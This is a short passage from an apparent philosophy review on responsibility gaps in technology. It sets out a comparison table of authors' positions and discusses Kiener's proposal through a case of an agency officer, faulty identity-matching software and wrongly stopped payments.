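| Control gaps (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp) | The duty to keep risks acceptable, and indirect blame | Control over the level of risk |
| Welcome gaps (Danaher) | Relief from responsibility for some tragic choices | A machine that can take over the choice |
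| Mutual vulnerability (Vallor and Vierkant) | Practices that make people more responsible | People whom the victims can reach |

*Responsibility gaps and technology* suggests that part of the dispute is an old one about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to attitudes such as resentment. Kiener's proposal will do little to satisfy someone who thinks that responsibility is mainly about when resentment is fitting, because the claimant has no reason to resent an officer who did everything right. It offers more to someone who thinks that responsibility is mainly about what people owe each other after a harm, because the officer can still explain what she checked, the agency can restore the payments and apologise, and the developers can change the software to require more than a name and a date of birth.
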